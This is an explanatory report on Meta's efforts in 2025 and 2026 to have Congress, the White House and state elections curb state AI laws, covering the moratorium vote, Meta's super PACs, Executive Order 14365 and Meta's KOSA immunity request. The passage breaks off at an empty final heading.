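# Meta's lobbying for federal preemption of state AI laws, 2025–2026

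## The ten-year moratorium and Meta's support for it, to July 2025

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram and develops the Llama family of AI models, wants the US Congress to override state AI laws, as do several other large technology companies. Their first serious chance came in the spring of 2025, when the House of Representatives passed a budget bill with a clause that barred states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. The Senate removed the clause on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. Meta had asked the White House for federal preemption in March, a trade group it belongs to lobbied for the clause, and an advocacy group it funds announced advertising in support. Meta itself is not known to have publicly endorsed the clause.

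### Preemption and the state laws at stake

Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law overrides a state law that conflicts with it. Lawyers call this preemption, and they also use the word when Congress bars the states from legislating on a subject at all. Congress normally replaces the state rules it preempts with a national rule. Obsolete's June 2025 newsletter article *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade* gives two examples, food labels in 1990 and trucking in 1994.

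Congress had passed no general AI law, and the states had acted first. By June 2025, state lawmakers had filed more than 1,000 AI bills that year, and 28 states had adopted at least 75 new measures, according to National Conference of State Legislatures figures that Tuquero (2025) reported for the fact-checking site PolitiFact.

Colorado had passed the broadest of the existing laws. From February 2026, it was to require developers and users of "high-risk" AI systems to take reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination. A California law, due to take effect in January 2026, required developers of generative AI to publish information about their training data. Tennessee's ELVIS Act of 2024 gave people rights over their own voices, including against AI imitations. Senator Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee and an opponent of the moratorium, argued in *Summary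 of AI Moratorium Provisions and Impacts on State Laws* (2025) that it put all three laws at risk.

### What the House clause covered

Section 43201 of the House bill gave the Department of Commerce $500 million to modernize federal computer systems with commercial AI. It also barred states, cities and counties from enforcing, for ten years, any law or regulation "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or "automated decision systems". States could still have passed such laws, though Cantwell doubted that many would.

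The last category, automated decision systems, was defined very broadly. It covered any computational process derived from machine learning, statistical modeling, data analytics or AI that issues a score, classification or recommendation "to materially influence or replace human decision making", according to the text reprinted in Transparency Coalition's *Guide to Congress’ proposed 10-year moratorium on state AI laws* (2025). This included much ordinary software, such as the rent-setting programs that Colorado and several cities had banned, and may also have included social media feeds. MultiState's *Congressional AI Moratorium Faces Legislative Hurdles as States Push Back* listed child-safety laws that restrict algorithmic recommendations among those the moratorium seemed likely to block. Meta's main products depend on such recommendations, so the definition was relevant to its existing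 business as well as its AI models.

The moratorium had two exceptions. States could still enforce any provision whose violation carried a criminal penalty. They could also enforce a law whose primary purpose and effect was to remove legal obstacles to AI or to speed up licensing, procurement and similar procedures, if it met two conditions. The law could impose no substantive requirement on AI unless federal law did so too or a general law imposed the same requirement on comparable systems without AI. Any fee had to be reasonable and treat AI and comparable non-AI systems alike.

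Summaries at the time, including those by MultiState and the Carnegie Endowment (2025), treated laws of general application as exempt in their own right. But the House text joins the conditions for exemption with "and", so a law would have had to meet all of them. An ordinary consumer-protection statute would fail the first, because its purpose is not to speed up AI. A state would have had to argue instead that such a statute does not "regulate" AI, and the courts would have had to decide.

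Because the moratorium treated civil and criminal law differently, states could have kept prosecuting people who spread sexual deepfakes, but victims would have lost the right to sue under laws such as Washington's. Arizona's civil penalty for deceptive deepfakes of candidates would have lapsed, as would the right to opt out of automated profiling, which Cantwell found in the privacy laws of 17 states. Cantwell thought the moratorium would also stop states from enforcing rules on the AI that their own agencies buy, while MultiState thought those rules would probably survive.

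### A policy clause in a budget bill

Most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to overcome a filibuster, but a budget reconciliation bill needs only a simple majority, which Republicans had with 53 seats. The Byrd rule limits what such a bill can include by letting any senator object to a provision that is "extraneous" to the budget. The presiding officer rules on the objection with the Senate parliamentarian's advice, and waiving the rule takes 60 votes.

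A ban on enforcing state laws neither raises nor spends federal money, so its supporters pointed to the accompanying $500 million appropriation and argued that state rules might interfere with the federal systems the money would buy. Pickering (2025), the chief executive of the trade group INCOMPAS, argued in a letter of 19 May to Brett Guthrie, the Republican chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, that the appropriation was nearly 5 percent of the Commerce Department's annual budget and that the item "clearly meets the test". Few observers were persuaded. Bloomberg's reporters thought the clause was unlikely to survive the Senate's rules, in a story that Accounting Today ran in full as *AI regulation ban tucked into GOP tax bill*.

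Guthrie's committee had released the draft late on Sunday 11 May. Democrats on the committee tried to strike the clause and lost in a party-line vote. Hogan Lovells' *US House of Representatives passes proposal to prohibit enforcement of state AI* records that, during the debate, Guthrie and two Republican colleagues said Congress would write a federal AI law and seek to lift the freeze before the ten years were up. Pickering likewise described a pause that would last until Congress legislated. But the clause had no provision ending the freeze when Congress passed a law, so if Congress had done nothing, the freeze would have lasted the full ten years.

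The committee approved its part of the bill by 29 votes to 24 early on 14 May (Bracy, *Proposed federal moratorium on US state-level AI regulation passes House committee*). Before the floor vote, House Republicans limited the clause to systems "entered into interstate commerce". They added the exemption for criminal penalties only at this stage, according to IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state level AI regulation heads to US Senate*. The House passed the whole bill on 22 May by 215 to 214. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican who voted for it, wrote on 3 June that she would have voted no had she known the clause was there. Because the margin was one vote, losing hers could have defeated a final bill that still contained the clause.

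### The broadband condition

Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, rewrote the clause to get it past the Byrd rule by tying it more closely to the budget. His text of 5 June replaced the outright ban on enforcement with a ten-year freeze that states would have to accept to receive money from BEAD, the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program. The federal government was distributing about $42 billion through BEAD to extend internet access.

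The central question became how much money a state would lose by refusing the moratorium. The first version put the whole $42 billion at risk. Cruz then limited the penalty to $500 million in new BEAD funds and renamed the moratorium a "temporary pause". The parliamentarian approved this on 21 June, to general surprise. Jason Van Beek, a former Senate aide who was lobbying against the clause for the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety nonprofit, told Obsolete he was "shocked by the initial ruling". Democrats objected that the wording still put the original $42 billion at risk, and on 26 June the parliamentarian reopened the matter. The next draft made clear that a state risked its share of the $42 billion only if it accepted some of the new $500 million.

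This measure was much weaker than the House clause because a state could keep its AI laws by turning down a share of $500 million. Obsolete pointed out that the BEAD money due to Montana equaled 22 percent of the state's budget, compared with 0.3 percent for New York. The broadband money would have been most persuasive in rural, mostly Republican states that regulated AI little, and least persuasive in the large Democratic states whose laws the industry most disliked.

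### The case for and against

Supporters objected to a "patchwork" of state laws. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) and allied business groups wrote to the Senate's leaders on 9 June that the patchwork would harm even states that passed no AI laws, because companies tend to build one national product that meets the strictest rules. Cruz argued that 50 sets of rules would drive AI development abroad and let China win the race.

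Opponents replied that the state laws seldom contradict one another. When Obsolete's writer asked for two laws that a company could not obey at once, Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank that backed the moratorium, pointed to 57 different definitions of AI in state legislation but gave no example of a contradiction. The opponents' reply is fair, but it doesn't resolve the Chamber's complaint. If a company can comply everywhere by following the strictest state's law, that state in effect sets national policy. The two sides disagreed about whether Congress could end that without passing a rule of its own.

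In a *New York Times* op-ed, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, sympathized with the wish for simpler rules but called the moratorium "far too blunt an instrument" that would leave "no ability for states to act, and no national policy as a backstop". Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who became one of the moratorium's main advocates in the House, had raised the same objection at a conference in February: "We can't preempt something with nothing."

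Republican objections were more often about federalism and particular state laws. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee wanted to protect her state's musicians, and she and Josh Hawley of Missouri vowed to strip the clause from the bill, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Titans Flex Clout to Leverage Tax Bill to Override State Laws* (2025). Rick Scott of Florida wanted states to remain free to innovate, and Ron Johnson of Wisconsin thought a decade "might be a little long". Outside Congress, opponents included 17 Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general, according to Inside Privacy, a blog of the law firm Covington. In a letter, 260 state lawmakers from both parties and all 50 states warned that the moratorium would wipe out laws on consumer transparency, patient protection and artists' rights.

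### The compromise and the 99–1 vote

On 29 June Blackburn and Cruz announced a deal that cut the freeze from ten years to five and exempted state laws on child sexual abuse material, children's online safety and the use of a person's name, likeness or voice. But these laws were exempt only if they placed no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI.

That test threatened to undo the exemptions. A statute written specifically for AI almost by definition burdens AI more than other software, so a company could argue in court that the statute failed the test. Tennessee's ELVIS Act, the kind of law Blackburn had set out to save, was exposed to this argument. Consumer Federation of America's *New AI Moratorium Deal Makes Provision More Dangerous for Consumers* (2025) called the new text worse than the old. INCOMPAS's *Cruz AI Framework* (2025), a statement from the day before the vote, took the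 other side, citing a law firm's memorandum that said generally applicable laws on likeness and child safety would remain intact. That assurance did not extend to state laws on those subjects that named AI.

Blackburn withdrew within about a day. Advocacy groups had seized on the loophole, according to Axios' *How advocates killed the AI moratorium* (2025). Blackburn returned to the original plan of removing the clause entirely, now with the Democrats Cantwell and Ed Markey and the Maine Republican Susan Collins. Their amendment passed 99–1 early on 1 July, during a 27-hour run of votes on the budget bill. Only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted to keep the moratorium. Later that day the Senate passed the rest of the bill 51–50, and President Trump signed it on 4 July.

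The tally overstates how many senators opposed the idea. Cruz voted to strike the clause after spending a month steering it through the Senate. Seven Republican senators had voiced reservations in the press by the end of June. Adding Collins and the 47 Democrats and independents suggests a chamber divided roughly 55 to 45. That was enough to defeat the clause, and once the compromise had failed, the clause's remaining supporters had no reason to go on record for an unpopular measure that was going to lose. "We're still gonna work it," said Guthrie afterwards, who still hoped for preemption eventually.

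### What is known of Meta's part

Meta's statements on preemption that spring predate the moratorium clause. In February the White House invited comments on a planned AI Action Plan through NITRD's *Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence (AI) Action* (2025), with a mid-March deadline. Meta gave its submission to a technology newsletter. According to Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan*, most of it argued for "open source" AI, meaning models that anyone may download and build on, and against export controls on them. Obsolete quotes a further request, for "federal preemption of state laws that conflict with the Administration’s pro-innovation agenda". Bloomberg reported that Meta also told the White House that state rules would raise compliance costs. Bloomberg dated those comments to April, probably because the White House released the submissions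 then. Washington Technology's *National AI Action plan should expand open-source offerings, respondents say* (2025) covered the publication of more than 10,000 of them.

Meta's request is worded more narrowly than section 43201 because it concerns only state laws that conflict with an "agenda." It could still cover almost any restriction on AI developers, since a restriction can conflict with a policy of promoting innovation without conflicting with the text of a federal law, which is the ordinary test for preemption. The submission is good evidence that Meta wanted the federal government to set aside restrictive state laws. It does not show that Meta wanted a ten-year freeze with nothing in its place, which nobody had yet put before Congress. Meta did not reply when Obsolete asked it for comment in June.

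The evidence that Meta worked for the clause itself comes mostly from journalists. On 18 June the *Financial Times*, citing unnamed sources, reported that lobbyists acting for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta were urging the Senate to adopt the ten-year ban. In its account of that report, PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Seek 10-Year Freeze on State AI Rules* names only one lobbyist, Pickering, a former congressman acting for INCOMPAS and its members, which include the four companies. Obsolete also describes the report as being about "a lobbyist" who worked on the companies' behalf. The report is therefore stronger evidence that Meta's trade group lobbied for the moratorium than that Meta's own staff did, although Meta's lobbying disclosures do list the budget bill, H.R. 1.

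A week later Bloomberg Government called the ban a "top priority" for large technology companies such as Meta and for venture capital firms such as Andreessen Horowitz, but gave no source for this. It also reported that companies had largely left the lobbying to trade associations, naming the Chamber of Commerce and INCOMPAS. An unnamed technology lobbyist told Obsolete that the big companies all wanted the moratorium but feared that asking for it directly would look greedy, which might explain why they relied on trade associations.

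The same lobbyist said that the idea had come from Andreessen Horowitz and that its success was a "fluke". A political consultant, also unnamed, said instead that it came from a coordinated effort by technology companies that faced AI bills in several states. The consultant called Meta and Andreessen Horowitz the most aggressive opponents of state AI safety rules. Neither source was neutral, since the lobbyist opposed the moratorium and the consultant was advising groups that opposed it.

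A trade group's position does not reliably show what any one member wants. TechNet, whose members include Meta, had come closer to the eventual clause than Meta did. In its comments on the Action Plan, it proposed a moratorium on state laws about the development of the most advanced models until national standards existed. But Anthropic also belonged to TechNet, and Anthropic's chief executive became one of the moratorium's best-known critics. INCOMPAS links Meta to the moratorium more strongly, because it campaigned for the clause itself from the House committee stage to the eve of the Senate vote. The Chamber's coalition letter adds little evidence about Meta, which did not sign it.

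The American Edge Project is an advocacy group that has received tens of millions of dollars from Meta. Transformer's *Meta-funded group floods Facebook with anti-AI regulation ads* describes its earlier advertisements against AI regulation. In June 2025 the group told Punchbowl News, according to Obsolete, that it was spending a seven-figure sum on cable and digital advertising in support of the moratorium. It is not publicly known whether Meta requested that campaign or gave money specifically for it. After the vote, the group's chief executive, Doug Kelly, told Axios that it was "disappointed by the outcome" and that China would benefit.

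## State elections, the defense bill and the executive order, from July 2025

The defeat of the moratorium left states free to keep regulating AI. Meta began spending on state legislative elections, first in California in August 2025 and then nationally. In Washington, Republican leaders tried that November to add preemption to the annual defense bill. When that failed, President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. The evidence of Meta's involvement is far stronger for the elections than for the two Washington efforts, because Meta announced its first political committees and election law requires such committees to report what they raise and spend.

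### Meta's super PACs

Meta lists four super PACs on its political engagement page and describes their purpose as electing state candidates "aligned with Meta's policy priorities". Super PACs are political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates.

The first was Mobilizing Economic Transformation Across California, whose first four initials spell the company's name. Two Meta policy executives, Brian Rice and Greg Maurer, ran it, and Meta gave it $20 million in 2025, according to the nonprofit newsroom CalMatters. It was meant to support candidates of any party who favored AI development. A Meta spokesperson said in a statement that "Sacramento's regulatory environment could stifle innovation, block AI progress", according to Fox Business' *Meta launches California Super PAC to support pro-AI policy candidates*.

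Meta then launched the American Technology Excellence Project, a super PAC for state races across the country, on 23 September 2025. Meta hired Brian Baker, a longtime Republican operative, and Hilltop Public Solutions, a Democratic consulting firm, to run it, and promised "tens of millions" of dollars, according to Axios' *Meta launches super PAC to fight AI regulation* (2025). The eventual figure was $45 million. Two more committees were active by the 2026 primaries: Forge the Future Project, which backed Republicans in Texas, and Making Our Tomorrow, which backed Democrats in Illinois. Press reports put Meta's total for all four committees at $65 million. The amounts for the first two already add up to that total, so the $45 million probably also funded the later two.

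In Texas, Forge the Future spent more than $1.2 million before the March primary. Waltens, an editor at the conservative news site Texas Scorecard, found that about $495,000 of it supported Kelly Hancock, who was running for comptroller, the state's chief financial officer. Hancock lost the nomination to Don Huffines. The group also spent between $152,000 and $194,000 supporting each of three state senate candidates, Trent Ashby, David Cook and Brett Ligon, and less than $40,000 supporting each of eight state house candidates.

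In the Illinois primary, also in March, Making Our Tomorrow spent about $750,000 on four legislative races, and only one of its candidates won, Paul Kendrick in Chicago, according to IPM Newsroom's *Super PAC scorecard*. Jamie Andrade, a sitting representative, lost, as did Aja Kearney and Adam Braun. Another outside committee, funded by the betting companies DraftKings and FanDuel, had also backed all three.

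California's results are harder to interpret because Meta also gave to a committee it did not control. California Leads, which got most of its money from Meta and Google, spent $17 million on moderate Democrats running against more left-leaning ones. In *Voters rebuked Elon Musk, but not California billionaires’ spending in down-ballot races*, Wolffe (2026) counted at least nine business-backed Democrats who won seats in November, and the candidates favored by the new tech-backed committees almost all won.

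One of the nine was Mark Pulido, a city councilmember running for the State Assembly. His main Democratic rival, the labor leader Ada Briceño, had the state party's endorsement and led in her own campaign's polls in April. Interest groups then spent $9.2 million attacking Briceño and promoting Pulido, with most of the money coming from Airbnb, Meta, Google and the cryptocurrency billionaire Chris Larsen. Briceño was eliminated in the June primary and blames the spending, which was more than 15 times what Pulido's own campaign spent.

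The November tally probably overstates what the spending achieved. Political analysts told KQED that the committees mostly won by supporting Democrats in safe Democratic districts (*Across California, Big Tech Spending Led to Election Wins*, 2026). The June primary was a harder test, and the tech industry's preferred candidates mostly fell short, according to KQED's *Silicon Valley Spent Millions on California's Primaries with Mixed Results*. That assessment covers races at every level and donors other than Meta.

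By then Meta had begun to pull back. Anastasakos (2026), in *Zuckerberg's $65M Political Power Play Takes A Turn*, relays a *New York Times* report that the American Technology Excellence Project refunded $22 million to Meta in July and August, and that the California committee refunded another $3 million. That left $40 million of the original $65 million. Meta called the refunds "adjustments" and would not explain them. The California committee still spent about $1.2 million supporting Xavier Becerra, the Democratic nominee for governor. California has not elected a Republican governor since 2006, so that race is a poor test of Meta's influence.

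Leading the Future is separate from Meta's committees, though reporters often mention them together. Its main funders are the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The Brennan Center, a policy institute at New York University's law school, described Leading the Future at its launch as a network of super PACs and nonprofits that expected to raise $100 million. Its best-known races were for Congress, while Meta's committees backed candidates for state office.

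Leading the Future's most prominent target was Alex Bores, a New York assemblymember who had sponsored the state's AI safety law and was running for the US House. Bores said the industry spent over $10 million against him. He finished second in the June 2026 primary, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had co-sponsored the same law, according to an NPR report carried by WYSU (2026). In November, most of the Republicans whom AI super PACs backed lost, including their biggest general-election bet, in South Carolina (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). These defeats are weak evidence about Meta, which spent its money elsewhere.

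### The patchwork argument

When Meta launched the national committee, Rice, the company's vice-president for public policy, explained its reasons in a statement printed by PYMNTS. Rice warned of a "growing patchwork of inconsistent regulations that threaten homegrown innovation and investments in AI" and called state lawmakers "uniquely positioned" to keep America ahead in technology. That seems inconsistent with Meta's request to the White House six months earlier for federal preemption, which would take AI regulation out of those lawmakers' hands. But both strategies serve the same end, because Congress has less to preempt when state legislatures decline to restrict AI.

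Meta told CIO Dive that states had seen more than 1,100 AI-related bills in 2025, citing the number as evidence of the patchwork. Most bills never become law, and many of the roughly 75 measures states had adopted by June dealt with narrow subjects such as deepfakes. The bill count is therefore a poor measure of the rules a company must follow, though it is a fair measure of how much legislation its lobbyists must track.

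The cost of complying with state AI laws is uncertain, and the closest estimates are for privacy laws. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that Meta lists among the groups it works with, estimated in 2022 that 50 separate state privacy laws could cost the economy more than $1 trillion over ten years, including at least $200 billion for small businesses. The estimate assumed that every state would pass such a law, but only about 20 had by 2025.

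Small companies have a stronger case than Meta against a patchwork of state laws. Meraz (2025), writing to a House hearing that May for the small company Zella Life, warned that a 50-state patchwork "will break startups and small companies like ours". Much of the cost of compliance is fixed, since a lawyer takes about as long to read a statute for a firm of ten people as for a firm of ten thousand. A 2019 assessment for California's justice department put the initial cost of the state's privacy law at about $50,000 for a firm with fewer than 20 employees and $2 million for one with more than 500. Meta, which took in over $160 billion in 2024, can afford to comply with many different state laws, and the patchwork may even help it if smaller competitors cannot.

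Meta probably objects more to what the state laws require than to the differences between them. A single strict federal law would remove those differences, but it would not give Meta the light regulation it has asked for.

### Two state laws compared

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act regulate developers of the most advanced AI models, and Meta is large enough to be subject to both if it trains such a model. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act that December, after legislative leaders agreed to amendments that brought it close to California's law. The table compares SB 53 with the amended RAISE Act.

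| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) |
|---|---|---|
| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Who bears the main duties | Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue that train a model using more than 10^26 computing operations | The same |
| Safety plan | Publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks | The same in substance |
| Deadline for reporting a serious safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
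| Where reports go | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

A company could satisfy both laws with one safety plan and a policy of reporting every incident within 72 hours, or within 24 hours in an emergency. But California also protects employees who report dangers, and New York requires large developers to register with the new office and contribute to its costs. These are small burdens for a company with $500 million in revenue, and startups like Zella Life are exempt from the main duties.

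The RAISE Act's history gives the other side some support. The version that the New York legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $30 million for repeat violations. California has no such ban, so if Hochul had signed that version, releasing a model could have been legal in California and illegal in New York. The two states' laws ended up alike because Hochul insisted on it, and other states don't have to copy them.

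Meta called SB 53 "a positive step" toward the balanced regulation it said it supported, only weeks after launching a committee to fight California's regulation of AI. Meta may find disclosure rules tolerable and be more worried about bills that would restrict its products or make it liable for harm. It may also have simply accepted a bill that was going to pass.

Congress had passed no equivalent of either law, so preempting them in late 2025 without a federal replacement would have removed a legal duty to publish safety plans and report incidents, leaving only voluntary promises. Meraz, like other supporters of the moratorium, hoped that Congress would then "quickly convene all stakeholders" and write national rules. Opponents thought a freeze would make federal rules less likely, because companies that no longer faced state laws would have less reason to accept a federal one.

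### The defense bill

Congress has passed a National Defense Authorization Act every year for more than six decades, so members often attach unrelated measures to it. In mid-November 2025 Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, said Republican leaders were considering adding preemption to the bill. Trump endorsed the idea on 18 November, calling for one federal standard in place of 50 state regimes, either in the defense bill or in a separate bill.

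The defense bill is not subject to the Byrd rule, so supporters of preemption did not have to present it as a budget measure. But unlike the reconciliation bill, the defense bill needed 60 votes in the Senate, and therefore Democratic support. Republican leaders never released a text, which made the plan hard to defend against people who feared another moratorium with nothing to replace the state laws. On 25 November, 36 state attorneys general wrote to Congress to oppose the plan. Ron DeSantis, the Republican governor of Florida, also objected. On 2 December Scalise conceded that the defense bill was not the place for preemption and said leaders would look for another. The final bill did not include it.

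Meta is not known to have publicly endorsed this attempt. The press documented lobbying by the industry as a whole. In October, Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) reported that Leading the Future had created an advocacy group, Build American AI, to run a multimillion-dollar advertising campaign for federal rather than state regulation. That group belonged to Meta's allies on the issue, not to Meta. Meta lists TechNet and NetChoice, two trade groups that favor preemption, among its memberships, and the Abundance Institute, which had backed the moratorium, among the outside groups it works with. But it states on the same page that it does not agree with every position such groups take.

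### Executive Order 14365

On 11 December 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which set out a policy of keeping America dominant in AI through a "minimally burdensome" national framework. It tried to weaken state laws in several ways at once:

- The attorney general was to form a task force within 30 days to sue states over AI laws that conflicted with the policy.
- The Commerce Department had 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state laws. States with such laws were to lose access, as far as federal law allowed, to BEAD broadband money left over after the program had paid for internet connections. Other agencies were to consider similar conditions on their grants.
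- The Federal Communications Commission was to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state rules.
- The Federal Trade Commission was to explain when its ban on deceptive practices overrides state laws that require AI systems to alter truthful output.
- Two White House advisers were to draft a bill for Congress that would preempt state AI laws.

The order said the draft bill should not preempt state laws on child safety, on data centers (apart from general permitting reforms) or on the AI that state governments buy and use. Those exemptions applied only to the bill, so the order did not stop the task force from suing over a child-safety law.

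None of this voided any state law. An executive order is an instruction to the executive branch, not a federal statute, so it cannot preempt state law by itself. The Supreme Court held in a 1986 case about the Federal Communications Commission that an agency can override state law only where Congress has given it the power. No statute clearly gives that commission authority over AI models. The task force can ask judges to strike down a state law as an unconstitutional burden on interstate commerce, but in 2023 the Court rejected such a challenge to a California pork law, even though most of the cost fell on producers in other states.

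The broadband condition has a similar weakness, since Congress controls federal spending and had just declined to impose it. A state that needs the money may still prefer to avoid a lawsuit it could lose. The order did not deter Hochul, who signed the RAISE Act about a week later.

NetChoice welcomed the order. Meta made no known public statement about it, and there is no public evidence that the company helped to write it. The order resembles Meta's March request to the White House, since both used a presidential policy rather than a federal statute as the standard for state laws. But several other companies and trade groups had made similar requests, so the resemblance cannot establish whose advice the White House took.

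The child safety exemption mattered more to Meta than to most AI companies because many of the state laws that most directly affect Facebook and Instagram concern children. Meta complains of a "patchwork" of these laws too, and wants app stores to be responsible for checking users' ages.

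## Preemption and the child-safety bills, 2026

In June 2026 Senator Blackburn, who had led the final effort to remove the moratorium a year earlier, was negotiating with White House staff over a package that would preempt some state AI laws and enact three bills on child safety and digital imitations. Meta had long opposed the best known of the three, the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA). It dropped its opposition about a week after news of the talks broke, and Reuters then reported that, in exchange, Meta had asked for immunity from lawsuits over harm to children. By the end of November Congress had passed neither the package nor any other law preempting state AI rules.

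### The bargain under discussion

The White House had asked Congress in March for a "minimally burdensome national standard" on AI, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Such a law would need 60 votes in the Senate, and so some Democratic support, which KOSA could attract. The Senate had passed an earlier version of KOSA 91 to 3 in 2024, though the House never did, and the Senate leaders of both parties supported the new one. In an analysis for IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, Zweifel-Keegan linked the White House's new approach to the coming midterm elections, which left little time to pass anything substantial.

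Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported the talks on 8 June. Loesel (2026), in *A Pyrrhic Bargain on AI Preemption*, describes the three bills and opposes all of them on free-speech grounds:

- KOSA, in its Senate version, would require platforms to use reasonable care in designing their features, so as to prevent harms to minors such as anxiety, eating disorders and compulsive use. This is the bill's "duty of care".
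- The App Store Accountability Act would require app stores to verify every user's age and get a parent's consent before a minor downloads an app. Meta supports it. The work of checking ages, and perhaps some of the liability, would fall on Apple and Google.
- The NO FAKES Act would give people a national property right in their voice and likeness, and would push platforms to take down AI replicas when someone complains.

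Blackburn's office called its approach "subject-matter" preemption. As Loesel explains the term, states could no longer regulate the topics the package covers but could still regulate AI in other areas. A state could, for instance, regulate the use of AI in hiring or require safety plans from AI developers, because none of the three bills covers either. The 2025 moratorium would have frozen both kinds of law without putting a federal rule in their place.

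How much narrower the new proposal was than the moratorium depends on how broadly one defines a subject. If the subject is the design features that KOSA regulates, few state laws are at risk. If it is children's safety online, most state laws on minors' use of social media could be preempted, including many that have nothing to do with AI and that the moratorium would not have affected.

White House staff seem to have considered the broader definition. In the second week of June, they briefed conservative child-safety groups on the package. *Republicans Face Last Chance Before Midterms to Protect Kids from Online Threats* (Mitchell, 2026), citing unnamed sources, reports that the staff's points included preempting state laws that conflicted with the federal bills, all state social media protections (such as age verification and parental consent), and state laws protecting minors from chatbots.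 A White House official told Mitchell that the meeting was preliminary and that the White House had no position on these proposals. Blackburn's spokesperson had earlier told Axios that the package was not "blanket pre-emption of all laws regulating AI or child safety".

Blackburn and the White House had released no text by mid-June, and some child-safety advocates withheld their endorsement until they could read one. The press confused even the basic terms. Stan (2026), in *White House offers to trade state AI preemption for federal online safety*, reported that the preemption would last three years, but that figure probably comes from a different proposal, which two House members had released four days before the Axios story.

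### The Obernolte–Trahan draft

Jay Obernolte, who had been one of the moratorium's main advocates in the House, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act on 4 June. It would bar states for three years from enforcing laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). States could still regulate how people and companies use AI, and generally applicable laws would remain in force.

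According to a document from Trahan's office, federal preemption would override California's law on publishing information about training data and part of another California law on watermarking AI content. The document said the safety laws for advanced models in California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", which in practice meant that federal rules would displace them too.

Those federal rules would be fairly demanding. The duty to publish a safety plan and the deadlines for reporting incidents closely follow California's SB 53. Large developers would also have to hire licensed outside auditors within a year of enactment and every six months after that. Each violation could cost up to $1 million a day. State attorneys general would share in enforcement, an arrangement the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026) compared to the Clean Air Act's.

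The draft answered the objection Obernolte had once made himself, that Congress can't preempt something with nothing. It didn't satisfy AI safety groups. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preemption a "generational mistake" that would turn the existing floor on state AI rules into a federal ceiling. The boundary between developing and using a model is also unclear. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* gives the example of chatbots. A state law about how companies offer them to the public would probably survive, but one requiring changes to how a company trains or tests the model might not.

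Meta made no known public statement on the draft. NetChoice, one of its trade groups, complained that the audits and data-sharing rules could expose trade secrets, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). The draft offered Meta less than Blackburn's package might have. The draft would mainly affect laws like SB 53, which Meta had called "a positive step", and would leave most state laws on children and social media in place.

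### Meta drops its opposition to KOSA

Meta helped derail KOSA in 2024 and continued to oppose it after its sponsors reintroduced it in 2025, according to Axios' *Meta settlement highlights Congress deadlock on kids' online safety*. Meta stopped opposing the bill on about 16 June 2026. The next day, the digital-rights group Fight for the Future issued a *Statement* that named Microsoft, Apple, X, Snap and Pinterest as companies that already supported it.

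Reuters then reported, citing a source familiar with the matter, that Meta had proposed dropping its opposition to KOSA in exchange for immunity from claims over harm to children. Proposed language seen by Reuters, and quoted in Insurance Journal's reprint of the story, would make online companies "immune from suit or liability under state law" for all claims of loss relating to the online safety or privacy of people under 18, or otherwise related to KOSA's provisions. It would also preempt state laws on children's online safety and privacy. Reuters found no indication that lawmakers would adopt the language, and Blackburn's spokesperson said her office had not seen it "and would never consider it".

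The evidence that Meta proposed this provision is better than a single anonymous source would normally provide. Meta at first declined to comment, according to an earlier version of the story in the Miami Herald. Its spokesperson, Stephanie Otway, later defended the provision to Reuters, saying that it "does not extinguish existing lawsuits, nor does it represent blanket immunity", and that it would set uniform national standards in place of "plaintiffs' lawyers or patchwork state legislation". In that statement, Otway disputed what the provision would do but didn't deny that Meta had asked for it.

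### Immunity and preemption

When Congress preempts a state AI statute, companies no longer have to follow it, but people they have harmed can usually still sue under older, more general state law, such as the law of negligence. Immunity bars the lawsuit itself, whatever state law it relies on. Courts sometimes read a preemption clause as barring private lawsuits too, but a clause confined to AI statutes would not block most suits under general state law.

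The lawsuits were the more urgent problem for Meta. Thousands of young users, families and school districts were suing it. In the first case to reach trial, early in 2026, a California woman's lawyers argued that Meta and YouTube knew features such as infinite scrolling were addictive and harmful. The jury awarded her $6 million from the two companies combined, and both planned to appeal. Meta can easily afford that sum, but thousands of similar awards would be a significant expense. A freeze on state AI laws would have done little to stop these cases, because they concern the design of social media and don't depend on AI statutes.

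Julia Duncan of the American Association for Justice, which represents trial lawyers, told Reuters that the provision would end any lawsuit still pending when it took effect. Her members earn fees from such suits, but her reading fits the published words better than Otway's. The language covers "all claims", and the part that Reuters quoted has no exception for cases already in court. Meta would have some basis for its view, since American courts generally presume that a new law does not change the consequences of past conduct unless Congress clearly says so. But if Meta wanted to leave existing lawsuits alone, it could have proposed a sentence saying so.

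### Why Meta changed its position

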